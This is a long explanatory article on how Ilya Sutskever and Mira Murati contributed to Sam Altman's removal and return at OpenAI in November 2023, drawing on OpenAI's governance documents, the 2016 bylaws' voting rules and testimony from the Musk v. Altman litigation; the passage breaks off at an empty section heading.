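# Ilya Sutskever's and Mira Murati's roles in Sam Altman's firing and return at OpenAI in November 2023

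## OpenAI's board in 2023 and the two executives

On 17 November 2023 the board of OpenAI, the San Francisco company behind ChatGPT, announced that it had removed the chief executive, Sam Altman. Five days later he had his job back, and three of the four directors who had voted to remove him were leaving the board. Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist, was one of the four and had written a 52-page memo on Altman's conduct for the other three. Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, supplied much of the material in the memo and became interim chief executive when Altman was removed. By 20 November both had signed a letter in which nearly all the staff threatened to leave unless the board resigned and Altman returned.

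How much their support mattered depends on what the board could do without them, and that depends on an unusual legal structure.

### A charity in charge of a company

OpenAI began in December 2015 as OpenAI, Inc., a Delaware nonprofit. It has no stock and so no shareholders. Its founding certificate, included in OpenAI's *Initial Registration Form* (2017) for California's charity registry, commits it to developing AI for the public benefit and rules out "the private gain of any person".

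Research on large AI systems turned out to need billions of dollars. In March 2019 OpenAI (2019) announced a for-profit arm that could take investors' money. The first investors could earn at most 100 times what they had put in, and any surplus belonged to the nonprofit. The nonprofit's board controlled the new company. The company's primary duty was to the OpenAI Charter, a statement of principles for bringing about artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI that can do most human work) for everyone's benefit. Investors and employees signed agreements that this duty came first, "even at the expense of some or all of their financial stake". Sutskever and Greg Brockman, another co-founder, wrote the announcement.

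The terms were no less strict in 2023. OpenAI's *Amended and Restated Limited Liability Company Agreement of Aestas, LLC* (April 2023), the contract for one of the group's holding companies, warns members on its first page that the company may never make a profit and has no obligation to.

The directors owed their duty to a mission, or to "humanity" as the press liked to put it, and investors had very little formal power over them. Microsoft had invested billions of dollars but had no board seat, though a backer of that size would normally ask for one and get it, according to the BBC's *How OpenAI created the perfect conditions for chaos*. Microsoft could not vote on who ran OpenAI, and it gained even a non-voting observer's place only on 29 November 2023, after the crisis, as PYMNTS's *OpenAI Board Gives Microsoft 'Non-Voting Observer' Status* reported. An investor told Fortune (2023) that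 the board had not told investors about the firing. The directors even had a say over what Microsoft had bought, because they would decide when OpenAI had reached AGI, and Microsoft's licence covered only technology from before that point, according to *Non-profit motives*.

Microsoft had no vote on OpenAI's board, but it had other leverage. Another article in Fortune (2023), published on the Monday after the firing, noted that investors might withhold future funding and that Microsoft could cut off the computing power that ran OpenAI's products. If the board had ignored these threats, it might have been left in charge of a company with little money or computing power.

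Sources differ on whether directors could own part of the company. Fortune wrote that none of them could, but the 2019 rules allowed a minority of directors to hold stakes and barred those who did from voting where investors' interests and the mission might conflict. In its statement of 17 November 2023, OpenAI (2023), the board said only that the *independent* directors held no equity. That wording does not rule out equity held by Sutskever, who later testified that he owned a stake when he left the company in 2024.

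OpenAI replaced this arrangement in October 2025. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, controls a public benefit corporation with ordinary shares, according to OpenAI's *Our structure*.

### Six directors, four votes

In the autumn of 2023 the board had six members. Three worked at OpenAI: Altman, Brockman (president of the company and chairman of the board) and Sutskever. The other three were independent directors: Adam D'Angelo, chief executive of the question-and-answer site Quora; Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur; and Helen Toner of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology.

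The bylaws OpenAI filed in 2017, dated January 2016, set separate procedures for removing a director and for removing the chief executive.

Only the corporation's "members" could remove a director, and the members were the directors then in office. They could do so at any time, "with or without cause", and without a meeting or advance notice. Signed consents were enough if as many members signed as would have been needed to win a vote with all of them present. With six directors, that meant four signatures. No clause stopped a director from voting on his own removal, so Altman and Brockman counted among the six.

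The board, acting as a body, could also dismiss the chief executive with or without cause, but the procedure was more awkward. A special meeting required at least 48 hours' notice to each director by telephone or electronic message, or four days by post. To act in writing without a meeting, every director had to sign. Either way, Altman would have known in advance because he was a director, and he could have blocked written action by refusing to sign.

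Four directors could get around this by first removing Altman and Brockman from the board, which they could do by signature and without notice. The four would then be the whole board, so their signatures would be unanimous. That they acted in this order is an inference from the bylaws, but it fits what came out later. The Verge's Hayden Field, in *Mira Murati’s deposition pulled back the curtain on Sam Altman’s ouster*, reported that four directors signed the document ending Altman's employment and naming Murati to replace him on 16 November, the day before the announcement. Brockman, the chairman, wrote afterwards that he had not known of any meeting to fire Altman, which would be unlikely if the board had sent out 48 hours' notice.

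The 2016 bylaws may not fully reflect the rules in force in 2023. They set a maximum of seven directors, but OpenAI had eight by March 2019, so the members had either amended that clause or were ignoring it. The majority rule seems to have lasted. The Economist's *OpenAI’s weird governance structure meant investors had no say* still cited the 2016 bylaws for it in 2023. David Schizer, a Columbia law professor who appeared as an expert for Elon Musk in his lawsuit against OpenAI, also concluded that a simple majority of the nonprofit's board could dismiss the chief executive until October 2025, according to a summary in Shopifreaks' *OpenAI changed its bylaws in 2025* (2026). Dismissal now requires two thirds of the for-profit company's non-employee directors.

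The three independent directors were one vote short of a majority, so they needed one of the three executives on the board to remove Altman. If all six directors voted, the independent directors could at best tie, and if the executives stayed away from a meeting, there was no quorum. Altman was very unlikely to vote against himself and Brockman was his ally, which left Sutskever.

The board had six members in November 2023. Three other directors had left earlier that year: Reid Hoffman, a venture capitalist whose charitable foundation had invested in OpenAI; Shivon Zilis, also from venture capital; and Will Hurd, a former Republican congressman. So the board had nine members when the year began, and the directors who removed Altman would not have had a majority then, even with Sutskever's vote.

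| Directors in office | Votes needed | Independent directors alone (3) | Independent directors and Sutskever (4) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 9 (start of 2023) | 5 | two short | one short |
| 8 | 5 | two short | one short |
| 7 | 4 | one short | enough |
| 6 (autumn 2023) | 4 | one short | enough |
| 4 (without Altman and Brockman) | 3 | enough | enough |

Two departures would have been enough for four directors to remove Altman, since four is a majority of seven. The third removed a possible extra vote for him. Nobody knows how Hoffman, Zilis or Hurd would have voted, because the question never came before them. Sutskever testified in 2025 that he had been waiting for a board whose majority was "not obviously friendly with Sam". He said a run of quick departures had produced one, and that removing Altman had not seemed feasible before then.

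Once Altman and Brockman were off the board, D'Angelo, McCauley and Toner were three of the four remaining directors (last row of the table) and could outvote Sutskever at any properly called meeting. As members, they could also elect new directors without him, or remove him, by signing a document. They needed him only for written resolutions of the board itself, which had to be unanimous. The three had needed his vote on 16 November, but from the 17th they hardly needed it. When he changed sides on the 20th, they lost an ally and a good deal of credibility with the staff, but kept their majority.

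### Sutskever and Murati

Sutskever co-founded OpenAI and was its chief scientist and a director. He worked under Altman but, as a director, could vote to dismiss him. Of the four directors who voted to remove Altman, only Sutskever worked every day among the people the decision would affect.

Murati was never a director and had no vote. According to *The CEO Is O̶u̶t̶ In*, she joined OpenAI in 2018 and became chief technology officer in 2022, leading the development of ChatGPT and the image generator DALL·E. By November 2023 she was in charge of research, product and safety, which the board stressed in its announcement when it declared its "utmost confidence" in her. Unlike the independent directors, she had watched Altman manage the company at close quarters and could plausibly run it the morning after he left. Before the vote, only her knowledge of Altman was useful to the directors. Afterwards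 they depended on her to run the company, but the bylaws gave them no way to make her continue.

### From 16 to 22 November 2023

- **Thursday 16 November.** The four directors sign the papers removing Altman and naming Murati. *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman* gives the same date for the vote.
- **Friday 17 November.** The board tells Altman, then the public, that he was "not consistently candid" with it. Murati becomes interim chief executive. Brockman loses the chairmanship and resigns from the company within hours.
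- **Saturday 18 November.** Investors press for Altman's return, and the board begins to discuss it.
- **Sunday 19 November.** Altman and Brockman come to OpenAI's offices to negotiate. The talks fail, and the board replaces Murati with Emmett Shear, a co-founder of the streaming site Twitch.
- **Monday 20 November.** Microsoft announces that it will hire Altman and Brockman. The employee letter appears, with Murati and Sutskever among the signatories, and Sutskever publicly expresses regret for his part in the firing.
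- **Tuesday 21 November.** The two sides agree on Altman's return under a new board: Bret Taylor, formerly of Salesforce, as chairman; the economist Lawrence Summers; and D'Angelo, the only director to stay on.
- **Wednesday 22 November.** Altman is chief executive again, without a seat on the board.

### What the evidence is

For more than a year, the public knew this story mainly through journalists citing anonymous sources, and only some of that reporting has held up well. In March 2025, Keach Hagey wrote in The Wall Street Journal that Sutskever had been waiting for the board's membership to change and had expected employees to cheer when Altman was fired. When OpenAI's lawyer later asked him about both claims under oath, Sutskever confirmed the first but said he had expected employees not to feel strongly either way, rather than to cheer.

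Sutskever testified in *Musk v. Altman*, which has produced most of the sworn evidence about these events. In the suit, Musk, a co-founder who left the board in 2018, accuses OpenAI and its leaders of abandoning the company's nonprofit purpose. Lawyers took depositions (questioning under oath before a trial) in 2025, and a jury heard the case in spring 2026. Sutskever appeared in person for about an hour, according to Wired's *Ilya Sutskever Stands by His Role in Sam Altman’s OpenAI Ouster*. Murati testified by video, according to Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk*. Fortune (2026) quoted testimony from Toner.

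Sutskever testified under oath, but he gave his deposition in October 2025, nearly two years after Altman's firing, and often replied that he did not remember. He also had money at stake, because he still owned part of OpenAI and its value had risen since he left. He thought OpenAI was probably paying his lawyers. Musk's side asked the judge to treat him as a hostile witness because he owned shares. She refused, but gave the lawyers on both sides more freedom in how they questioned him.

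The trial exhibits include text messages from the time and the Altman memo. They were written without hindsight, so they are the best guide to what people believed in November 2023. They are weaker evidence that those beliefs were true, because somebody chose which messages to keep and pass on. The record also has gaps, since Musk's lawyers complained on the day of the deposition that they had still not received the Brockman memo, a second document in which Sutskever criticised OpenAI's president.

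The deposition needs care because many people have read it in a plain-text transcript that contains only some of its pages. That text starts at page 128 and jumps from 132 to 166, from 169 to 300 and from 312 to 349. One of these gaps omits Sutskever's answer when Musk's lawyer asks him why the board decided to resign and bring Altman back.

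## How the case against Altman was put together, September 2022 to 16 November 2023

### Murati's complaints to Altman

The paper trail begins with a list of complaints about Altman that Murati wrote and apparently gave to him. She dated it 30 September 2022, more than a year before the firing and two months before OpenAI released ChatGPT. Field quoted from it at length after it became a trial exhibit.

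Much of what Murati wrote concerned pace. She wrote that constant panic about projects and people "generates chaos and churn", and that the executives talked about focus but tried to do everything fast because priorities kept changing. She also objected to the company's top goal of reaching $100 million in revenue. By her account, Altman's position was that it didn't matter how they got there. The number may well have come from Microsoft. Musk's lawyers wrote in a filing, excerpted in *'Sideshow' concerns and billionaire dreams* (Heath, 2026), that Microsoft told Altman OpenAI needed $100 million in revenue to secure its next $10 billion. If so, Altman was passing on some of the pressure Murati disliked.

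She asked Altman to tell her directly if he had worries about the applied AI team, so that she didn't hear them from other people. She wanted him to "get informed" and to propose changes through official channels. When he was unsure how a project was going, he should come to her and set up in-depth reviews until he was satisfied. She noted that he often told her some person or area was failing, but also that he didn't know what was going on and so might be wrong, and that these statements seemed to conflict.

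In the passages Field quoted, Murati wanted Altman to stop going around her, but she did not call him a liar or suggest replacing him. In her video deposition she stood by the criticisms and described her concerns as "completely management related". But her testimony went further than the 2022 list. *Under Threat of Perjury* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) reported that when a lawyer asked whether Altman had been candid with her by the autumn of 2023, she answered "Not always". She also agreed with the lawyer's wording that he had undermined her and pitted executives against one another. The Standard quoted her as being worried about Altman "saying one thing to one person and completely the opposite to another person".

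### Sutskever's year of waiting

Sutskever testified that he had considered proposing Altman's removal for at least a year, which dates his doubts back to roughly the time of Murati's list. He said "planning" was the wrong word for this "because it didn't seem feasible", according to extracts from the deposition that the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz published in *OpenAI*. The departures from the board in 2023 made Altman's removal seem feasible.

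When Sutskever testified in person in May 2026, he confirmed that he had been thinking about acting against Altman for at least a year and said he had prepared his memo at the board's request, according to Reuters' *Ex-OpenAI exec Sutskever says he spent a year gathering proof* (2026). The article's headline, like some other coverage, instead describes a year spent collecting evidence. Bloomberg Government also reported that he had spent a year thinking about his concerns. In his deposition, Sutskever had said more specifically that the independent directors asked him for the memo. He may have kept some material during that year, but he confirmed under oath only that he had been considering Altman's removal.

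A file built up over a year would suggest that Sutskever prepared a case against Altman and then surprised the directors with it. If he wrote the memo because they asked for it, they were already taking the matter seriously and wanted something in writing.

According to Fortune, Toner testified that the firing started with Sutskever reaching out to confide his concerns. So he talked to the directors before he was asked for a written account.

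Sutskever also testified that he had been discussing Altman's removal with Murati "for a long time", according to Reuters. But Murati testified that she wanted Altman to remain chief executive, according to The Standard. Both statements can be true, since people can discuss removing a boss without deciding that they want to. But it's quite possible that Murati and Sutskever understood the purpose of her complaints differently.

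### What the directors already held against Altman

By the time Sutskever approached them, the independent directors already had their own grievances, mostly about how Altman treated the board. Heath's excerpts from Toner's and McCauley's depositions give the details.

In April 2023 Altman emailed the board to say that D'Angelo's conflict of interest had grown too large and that he should probably step down. D'Angelo's company, Quora, had a product called Poe that used language models from OpenAI and some of its competitors. Toner was surprised, because the directors had already decided that a director could not be closely involved with a company training its own advanced language models in competition with OpenAI, and Quora wasn't training any. When she pointed this out, Brockman said instead that D'Angelo's position as both a customer and a director was causing communication problems inside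 the company.

Toner persuaded Altman to raise that problem with D'Angelo before trying to remove him. She later learned that Altman had never tried to solve it and had told D'Angelo only that he disliked Poe's use of models from Anthropic, a rival AI company. She concluded that Altman and Brockman were looking for an excuse to get rid of a director who had begun to supervise them more actively.

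D'Angelo also discovered that Altman owned the OpenAI Startup Fund, which invested in young companies. Some founders and investors at a dinner had asked him how the fund worked, and when he emailed the board to find out, the directors learned of Altman's ownership from the replies. This bothered Toner because Altman was supposed to be a board member with no financial interest in OpenAI, and he hadn't told the other directors.

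The board was also deadlocked over who should join it. The directors had considered several AI safety researchers, including Paul Christiano and Ajeya Cotra, while Altman generally proposed people with a background in commercial startups. Toner said Altman stalled and contributed significantly to the deadlock. Altman also suggested making a campaign contribution of several hundred thousand dollars to Will Hurd, a former congressman he expected to return to the board. He dropped the idea after the three independent directors told him it was inappropriate.

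Toner learned of ChatGPT's release from screenshots on Twitter, according to Robertson, Lopatto and Field (2026), who covered the trial live. She wasn't surprised, because she was used to the board not knowing much. Shivon Zilis, then a director, testified that the entire board had been extremely concerned about the lack of communication. Zilis is not a neutral witness, since she has four children with Musk, but she had no part in the firing and sent Altman a supportive message after it.

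McCauley's deposition contains the nearest thing to an official list of reasons. A lawyer read her six incidents, and she agreed that each had played a part:

- the failure to add an AI safety expert to the board;
- Altman's statement that three enhancements to GPT-4 had all passed safety review;
- a test of GPT-4 in India that went ahead without such a review, which he did not disclose;
- his failure to tell the board about ChatGPT before its release;
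- his false claim that McCauley had said Toner should obviously leave the board;
- his false claim that the legal department had exempted GPT-4 Turbo, a newer model, from safety review.

The directors knew first-hand about at least three of these, the board search, ChatGPT and the remark attributed to McCauley, so they didn't need Sutskever or Murati to tell them. McCauley mentioned screenshots only when the lawyer came to GPT-4 Turbo.

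The remark about Toner arose from a separate dispute. In October 2023 she and several colleagues published a paper that compared OpenAI's release of ChatGPT unfavourably with Anthropic's more cautious approach, and Altman wanted her off the board. Sutskever testified that he had at one point supported removing her. The bylaws required the votes of four of the six directors, so Altman, Brockman and Sutskever would have needed one more. If McCauley really had thought that Toner should go, her vote would have been enough. That may be why the three independent directors took the false attribution so seriously, though this is an inference from the voting rules, and McCauley did not testify to it.

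### The Altman memo

Sutskever sent the memo to the three independent directors in the autumn of 2023. On its first page he accused Altman of a "consistent pattern of lying", of undermining his executives and of pitting them against one another. Under oath he confirmed that this had been his view. When a lawyer asked what action he had thought appropriate, he answered, "Termination". *Ilya Sutskever's OpenAI Deposition* (2025), a blog post on the transcript, treats that answer as the central point.

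Sutskever organized the material by the type of misconduct he alleged. One part dealt with lying, another with pitting people against each other, and another with Altman's alleged retaliation against Murati after she gave him feedback. Much of the evidence was screenshots, and Sutskever testified that most of them, perhaps all, had come from Murati.

Some of the examples were old. In the section "Pitting People Against Each Other", Sutskever listed "Daniela versus Mira", meaning Daniela Amodei, who had left OpenAI around the end of 2020 and co-founded Anthropic. He was asked in his deposition who had told him about this and answered "Mira", according to extracts published by thezvi.

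Another example involved Sutskever himself. Daniela's brother Dario Amodei, also a future founder of Anthropic, had wanted to run all of OpenAI's research and to have Brockman fired. A lawyer asked Sutskever why he blamed Altman for what Dario Amodei wanted. Sutskever replied that he had faulted Altman for neither accepting nor rejecting the conditions. Sutskever knew this situation at first hand, but what he described sounds more like indecision than scheming. Robertson and colleagues reported similar testimony from Murati, who said that Altman put off controversial decisions and told people what they wanted to hear, and that he continued to do so after his return.

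Sutskever sent the memo as a disappearing email because he was afraid it would leak. He kept it from Altman because he believed that if Altman learned of the discussions, he would find a way to make them go away. Sutskever had some reason to think so, since Altman had already tried to get two of the three recipients off the board. But the secrecy also meant that Altman had no chance to answer the memo before the directors acted on it, so any mistakes in it were likely to go uncorrected.

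Published page counts for Sutskever's material differ, probably because some include his separate memo on Brockman. The Altman memo, Exhibit 19 at the deposition, has 52 pages. In The New Yorker in April 2026, Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz described "some seventy pages" of material from Sutskever. If that figure covers both memos, the Brockman memo is a little under twenty pages long.

Farrow and Marantz also drew on documents by Dario Amodei, and described the whole collection as "an accumulation of alleged deceptions and manipulations", according to Semafor's *New Yorker investigation raises questions over Sam Altman's trustworthiness* (2026). Some directors took the documents as proof that Altman could not be trusted. How much the documents proved depends on where the individual claims came from, and two can be traced through the questioning in the lawsuit.

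### The Y Combinator claim

Altman ran Y Combinator, which invests in start-ups, until 2019. Sutskever wrote in the memo that the firm had pushed Altman out for behaviour like that he was now accused of at OpenAI. If true, this would have mattered a great deal, because a previous employer would have seen the same pattern and reached the same conclusion.

Sutskever had heard the claim from Murati, who had heard it from Brad Lightcap, OpenAI's chief operating officer. He testified that he had not checked it with Lightcap or anyone else. Paul Graham, a co-founder of Y Combinator, publicly contradicted it in May 2024, writing that the firm had not fired Altman but had asked him to choose between running Y Combinator and running OpenAI. Graham is an old ally of Altman's, so his denial doesn't settle the matter, but unlike Sutskever, he was there. A phone call to him or Lightcap in October 2023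 would at least have warned the directors that the claim was disputed.

Sutskever said in the deposition that he had fully believed what Murati told him. He said he had since learned how important first-hand knowledge is in such matters, and that second-hand knowledge should be a reason to investigate further.

### GPT-4 Turbo and the deployment safety board

The second claim is stronger. Altman allegedly told Murati that the legal department had decided that GPT-4 Turbo did not need to go through the deployment safety board (DSB), an internal group that reviewed risky models before release and was separate from the board of directors. GPT-4 Turbo was a cheaper and faster version of GPT-4 that OpenAI announced on 6 November 2023.

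Sutskever put this in the memo too, and admitted in his deposition that he knew of it only second-hand. But Murati, the original witness, has testified about it, as Peters (2026) reported in *Mira Murati tells the court that she couldn't trust Sam Altman's words*. After Altman made the statement, she checked with Jason Kwon, who had joined OpenAI as its general counsel, and found that what Kwon was saying and what Altman was saying "were not the same thing". To be safe, she made sure the model went through the DSB. When a lawyer asked whether Altman had been telling the truth, she answered "No".

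Murati knew firsthand what Altman and Kwon had each told her, but she could not know firsthand what Kwon or another lawyer had told Altman beforehand. Showing that Altman lied would require ruling out that he had misunderstood a lawyer or spoken to a different one. Murati herself called the discrepancy "misalignment", a much milder word than "lie". Kwon could clear this up, but Peters's report gives his side only through Murati. It also contains no answer from Altman to this charge. When The Verge asked him more generally why the board had lost trust in him, he said that would be a better question for the directors.

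Murati, Sutskever and McCauley also don't amount to three separate witnesses to the episode, because Sutskever was repeating what he had learned from Murati. McCauley testified that the directors "saw screenshots to that effect". If these were the screenshots in the memo, they probably came from Murati too. They would still be better evidence than a retelling, because they date from the time and the directors could read the words themselves.

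Murati sent the model through the DSB anyway, so it was not released without review. But the directors relied on Altman to tell them whether OpenAI was following its own safety procedures, and now it looked as if he had misdescribed those procedures to the executive who was supposed to carry them out.

### What Murati told the directors

The directors spoke to Murati themselves, as well as getting her views through Sutskever. Hagey reported in The Wall Street Journal that Murati told them that Altman and Brockman's working relationship made her job very difficult. When she had earlier given Altman feedback about it, he brought the head of human resources to their one-to-one meetings for weeks, until she told him that she did not intend to take her feedback to the board. This may be the retaliation that Sutskever described in the memo.

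According to Field, Toner testified that Murati's conversations with the directors had been "a significant factor in our decision to fire Sam". The New York Times, cited by Fortune (2024), had earlier suggested that the board seized on her criticism in part to force Altman out. Murati later defended what she had told the directors and has not denied talking to them.

These conversations let the directors question the memo's main source, but did not give them a second one. Sutskever had not questioned Lightcap at all. For independent support, the directors had to rely on their own dealings with Altman, which provided plenty: the attempt to remove D'Angelo, the startup fund, and the remarks falsely attributed to McCauley.

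Toner testified that the concerns of Murati and Sutskever had materially advanced the board's own. She described a pattern of deceit, resistance to oversight and manipulation of the board's processes, along with management problems. No single incident had decided the matter. The two executives seem to have helped mainly by showing the directors that people who worked for Altman shared their complaints about him. It was harder for a director who had caught him in one misleading statement to put it down to carelessness once his chief scientist and his chief technology officer had both described the same habit.

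The case against Altman could lose a few examples and still hold. Most of McCauley's list, for instance, does not depend on the Y Combinator story. The case is weaker on his management, because so much of that evidence came from Murati, and the directors would be in difficulty if she declined to stand behind it.

### The decision of 16 November

On Thursday 16 November the four directors signed the papers removing Altman and appointing Murati. Sutskever and Toner were both among the four, although he had once been willing to see her removed from the board. He has since called the process rushed.

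Murati learned of the decision that night, according to a post Brockman published the next day, and the rest of the management team found out only after it had taken effect. Sutskever texted Altman the same evening, asking him to talk at noon on Friday.

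## Murati as interim chief executive and Sutskever's change of side, 17 to 22 November 2023

### The call and the staff meeting

Altman was in Las Vegas for the Grand Prix when he joined a video call at noon on Friday and Sutskever read him the board's decision to fire him. Altman later testified that the directors told him only that he had not been consistently candid, and wouldn't elaborate. He warned them that announcing the firing in a blog post would cause chaos, and they said it was too late to stop, as Lopatto and Field (2026) reported in *All of the updates from Elon Musk and Sam Altman’s battle*.

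Sutskever then called Brockman. The board had removed Brockman as chairman but expected him to stay at the company, according to Fortune (2023), so the directors seem to have planned on losing only Altman. Brockman resigned within hours, and three senior researchers followed him. One was Jakub Pachocki, the director of research, who resigned in support of Altman. Sutskever had written in the Altman memo that Altman had set Pachocki against him by telling the two men conflicting things about how the company would be run.

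At a company-wide meeting, at least two employees asked Sutskever whether the firing was a "coup" or a "hostile takeover", according to a transcript obtained by The Information. He rejected that description and defended the decision. He had not expected employees to feel strongly either way, so he was probably unprepared for their anger.

### Murati's two days in charge

Murati took the interim post, but she did not want to serve unless the board could "legitimize" its decision, according to Toner's testimony, as reported by Field. *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman* says that Murati and other executives gave the directors 30 minutes to explain the firing or resign, and said they would quit otherwise. The executives did not quit, and they kept negotiating with the board through the weekend.

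Murati demanded reasons for Altman's firing even though she had supplied many of them. She knew mainly about his management and may have known little about the directors' other grievances, which concerned his dealings with the board. One of these was that he had falsely attributed a remark about Toner to McCauley.

Over the weekend, Murati tried to bring Altman and Brockman back. Bloomberg News reported that she intended to rehire both and was discussing it with D'Angelo, while she, chief operating officer Brad Lightcap and Jason Kwon pressed for a new board. Her text messages suggest she considered the rehiring done. When Altman asked whether D'Angelo knew she had rehired him, she said yes. As interim chief executive she could presumably hire staff, but only the board could give Altman his old job back.

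The directors looked for someone else to run the company. Nat Friedman, a former head of GitHub, and Alexandr Wang of Scale AI reportedly turned them down. On Sunday they appointed Emmett Shear.

Murati and Altman exchanged 78 texts over the 14 hours around that decision, and Field quoted from them after they became trial exhibits. Altman wrote that D'Angelo was trying to get the board to agree to some new "configuration". He said he and Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, had told D'Angelo that it wouldn't work and that they needed to prepare a "plan b". Later Altman asked Murati whether things looked "directionally good or bad", because Nadella and others were anxious. She replied "Directionally very bad" and "Sam this is very bad."

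Altman asked to join the meeting, and Murati told him the board didn't want him there. He offered to walk away if that would help. She said the directors were convinced that he had to go: "They've walked me through all the reasons and the issues with you". Altman wondered why, then, they had been saying all weekend that they wanted him back. Murati told him they wanted a new chief executive that night, and that it would not be her. She called the new chief executive a "rando twitch guy" and hoped Nadella could "help undo this".

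Field puts this part of the conversation at about 2:30 on Monday morning. That is probably not San Francisco time, because Murati wrote that the board wanted its new chief executive in place "tonight", and news of Shear's appointment was out before midnight on Sunday. If the timestamps are in Universal Time, she was writing at about 6:30 on Sunday evening in San Francisco, before the appointment.

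The directors stood by their decision in a statement that Sunday, saying Altman's lack of transparency had undermined their ability to supervise the company. Murati texted Nadella that she was "not putting [her] name on this", apparently meaning that statement. By then she openly supported Altman, but in the messages Field quoted, she never told him that some of the board's reasons had come from her.

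### Toner's criticism and Murati's reply

Toner testified that Murati was "strikingly unsupportive" and "remarkably passive" after the firing, and seemed uninterested in telling her team that her own conversations with the directors had helped bring it about. Toner compared her to someone checking the direction of the wind who "didn't realize that she was the wind", and said Murati did not seem to understand that she had "a pivotal role to play in legitimizing this decision herself".

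Murati and the board were each waiting for the other to make the firing seem legitimate. The directors had good reason to look to her. Most of the staff knew them slightly, if at all, while Murati ran research, product and safety and could have said that the complaints about Altman came from inside the company. But Sutskever had defended the firing to the staff on Friday with little effect. If Murati had joined him, employees might have taken the charges more seriously, or they might have concluded that she had plotted against Altman too.

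Murati may also have had personal reasons for saying little. The New Yorker reported in 2026 that Altman told her during the crisis that his allies were looking for damaging information about her and the others behind his removal. Altman said he did not remember this.

Murati gave her own explanation in testimony reported by Robertson and colleagues. She said that the board "had not followed a process that could be trusted", that OpenAI was at "catastrophic risk of falling apart", and that she wanted Altman back. Toner's testimony partly supports Murati's criticism of the process. Toner acknowledged that the directors had neither let Altman or Brockman give their side nor pulled their personnel files. The directors had also consulted no investors or customers, according to Field and Lopatto (2026), in the same live coverage of the trial.

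In June 2026 Murati replied to the criticism more directly, saying that OpenAI would probably have fallen apart had she not acted. That is a reasonable defence of her efforts to get Altman back, but it doesn't explain why she kept quiet about her part in the case against him, which was Toner's more pointed complaint. Telling the staff about it on Friday would have hurt her standing with Altman, but it seems unlikely to have made the company less stable than it already was.

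### Whether OpenAI had to survive

The executives and the directors also disagreed about what the board should protect. In his deposition, Sutskever recalled the executives saying at a meeting that OpenAI would be destroyed if Altman did not return, and that this would be inconsistent with its mission. He said Toner replied that OpenAI's destruction would be consistent with the mission, and he thought she had put it even more directly than that.

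He was recalling the remark two years later, but employees had complained about it at the time. They wrote in their letter that the board had told the leadership team that allowing the company to be destroyed "would be consistent with the mission".

Toner's answer is a defensible reading of OpenAI's founding documents. The directors' duty was to the mission, and the company was a means to it. The OpenAI Charter commits the organisation to stop competing with another safety-conscious project, and start assisting it, if that project comes close to building AGI first. But nobody had shown that OpenAI's collapse that week would benefit humanity, and most of its researchers would probably have carried on the same work at Microsoft. Toner's answer was also a terrible thing to tell people whose jobs were at stake.

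Sutskever testified that he could imagine "hypothetical extreme circumstances" in which destroying OpenAI would serve the mission, but that at that point the answer was "definitely" no.

Sutskever also disagreed with the other directors about a merger with Anthropic. By his account, Toner told the directors on a call on Saturday or Sunday about a proposal for Anthropic to merge with OpenAI and take over its leadership. He did not know whether she or Anthropic had made the first approach. The directors then held a second call with Anthropic's leaders, including Dario and Daniela Amodei, who were excited about the idea but raised practical obstacles. The talks went on "extremely briefly".

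Sutskever was "very unhappy" about the proposal. He remembered the other directors as "a lot more supportive", Toner most of all, though he could not definitely recall anyone arguing for it. At the trial he said more mildly that he was "not excited", according to CTech's *Ilya Sutskever reveals $7 billion OpenAI fortune during trial*.

Toner confirmed much of Sutskever's account. Field and Lopatto reported that the board discussed both a merger and making Dario Amodei chief executive of OpenAI, and that Toner called it "an option worth considering among our set of difficult options". Sutskever had described her as more enthusiastic than that. Amodei refused to negotiate, according to news reports in 2023, which is also hard to reconcile with Sutskever's description of Anthropic as excited, though Amodei could have been interested on the call and declined soon afterwards. Anthropic does not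 appear to have responded publicly to Sutskever's account.

OpenAI's lawyer raised the subject in the deposition, shortly after asking about Toner's past association with Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation linked to Daniela Amodei's husband, Holden Karnofsky. The questions suggested that Toner favoured Anthropic for personal reasons, but Sutskever's answers don't establish that. They do show that by the weekend the other directors were prepared to consider giving OpenAI to a competitor, while he wanted it to survive as it was.

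### Money, Microsoft and the employee letter

The firing also put on hold a tender offer that Thrive Capital had been about to lead, in which employees could have sold some of their shares at a valuation of about $86 billion. The company's agreements put its mission ahead of employees' financial stake, but employees who wanted to sell now had a strong reason to want Altman back.

Nadella announced that Altman and Brockman would lead a new AI group at Microsoft, and offered to hire everyone else at OpenAI. He testified that what "started off as, essentially, a bunch of people leaving" had turned into talk of a new company, which worried him. Field and Lopatto reported that he wanted to "hang onto the band" one way or the other. His offer meant that OpenAI's staff could resign and still have a job. If they had accepted, OpenAI would have kept its name, charter and board but lost nearly everyone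 who could build its models.

Altman testified that he was tempted by a pure research effort at Microsoft, where he could have had an easier life and made "a ton of money". He said he went back to OpenAI because he cared about the mission and the people.

Employees who signed the letter of 20 November threatened to leave for the new Microsoft group unless every director resigned. They also demanded that the board reinstate Altman and Brockman and appoint two new lead independent directors, suggesting Bret Taylor and Will Hurd. They accused the board of jeopardising their work and undermining the mission and the company, and complained that it had replaced Murati "against the best interests of the company".

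Published signature counts differ mainly because people kept signing. Fortune (2023) reported more than 500 signatories on the Monday, including Murati. A later count was 745 out of about 770 employees, or 97 per cent, and Field put the total above 750. The total shows that hardly anyone was willing to stay on the board's terms, but it is weaker evidence of what employees thought of Altman. Some wanted the tender offer to go through, and Toner has since said that many feared retaliation if they did not support him.

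Accounts of when Murati signed the letter seem to conflict. Field called her the first signatory, while The New Yorker wrote that she signed "eventually". The letter mentions both her replacement by Shear and the new Microsoft group, so nobody can have signed that version before late on Sunday. By early Monday she was calling it "our petition" in a text to Kevin Scott, Microsoft's chief technology officer. She therefore signed within hours of its being written. Field is right that her name comes first, but she may not have been the first to sign, since executives' names often go at the top of such a list. "Eventually" is fair only if one counts from Friday, when she accepted the board's appointment.

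When Altman asked Murati overnight whether it was time to send the letter, she said it "wouldn't matter", because the directors "don't care if everyone quits" and didn't want his "hand on agi". She was more hopeful in her text to Scott, telling him they were close to getting the board to resign. When he asked, "For real this time?", she said she thought so because Sutskever had signed.

### Sutskever changes sides

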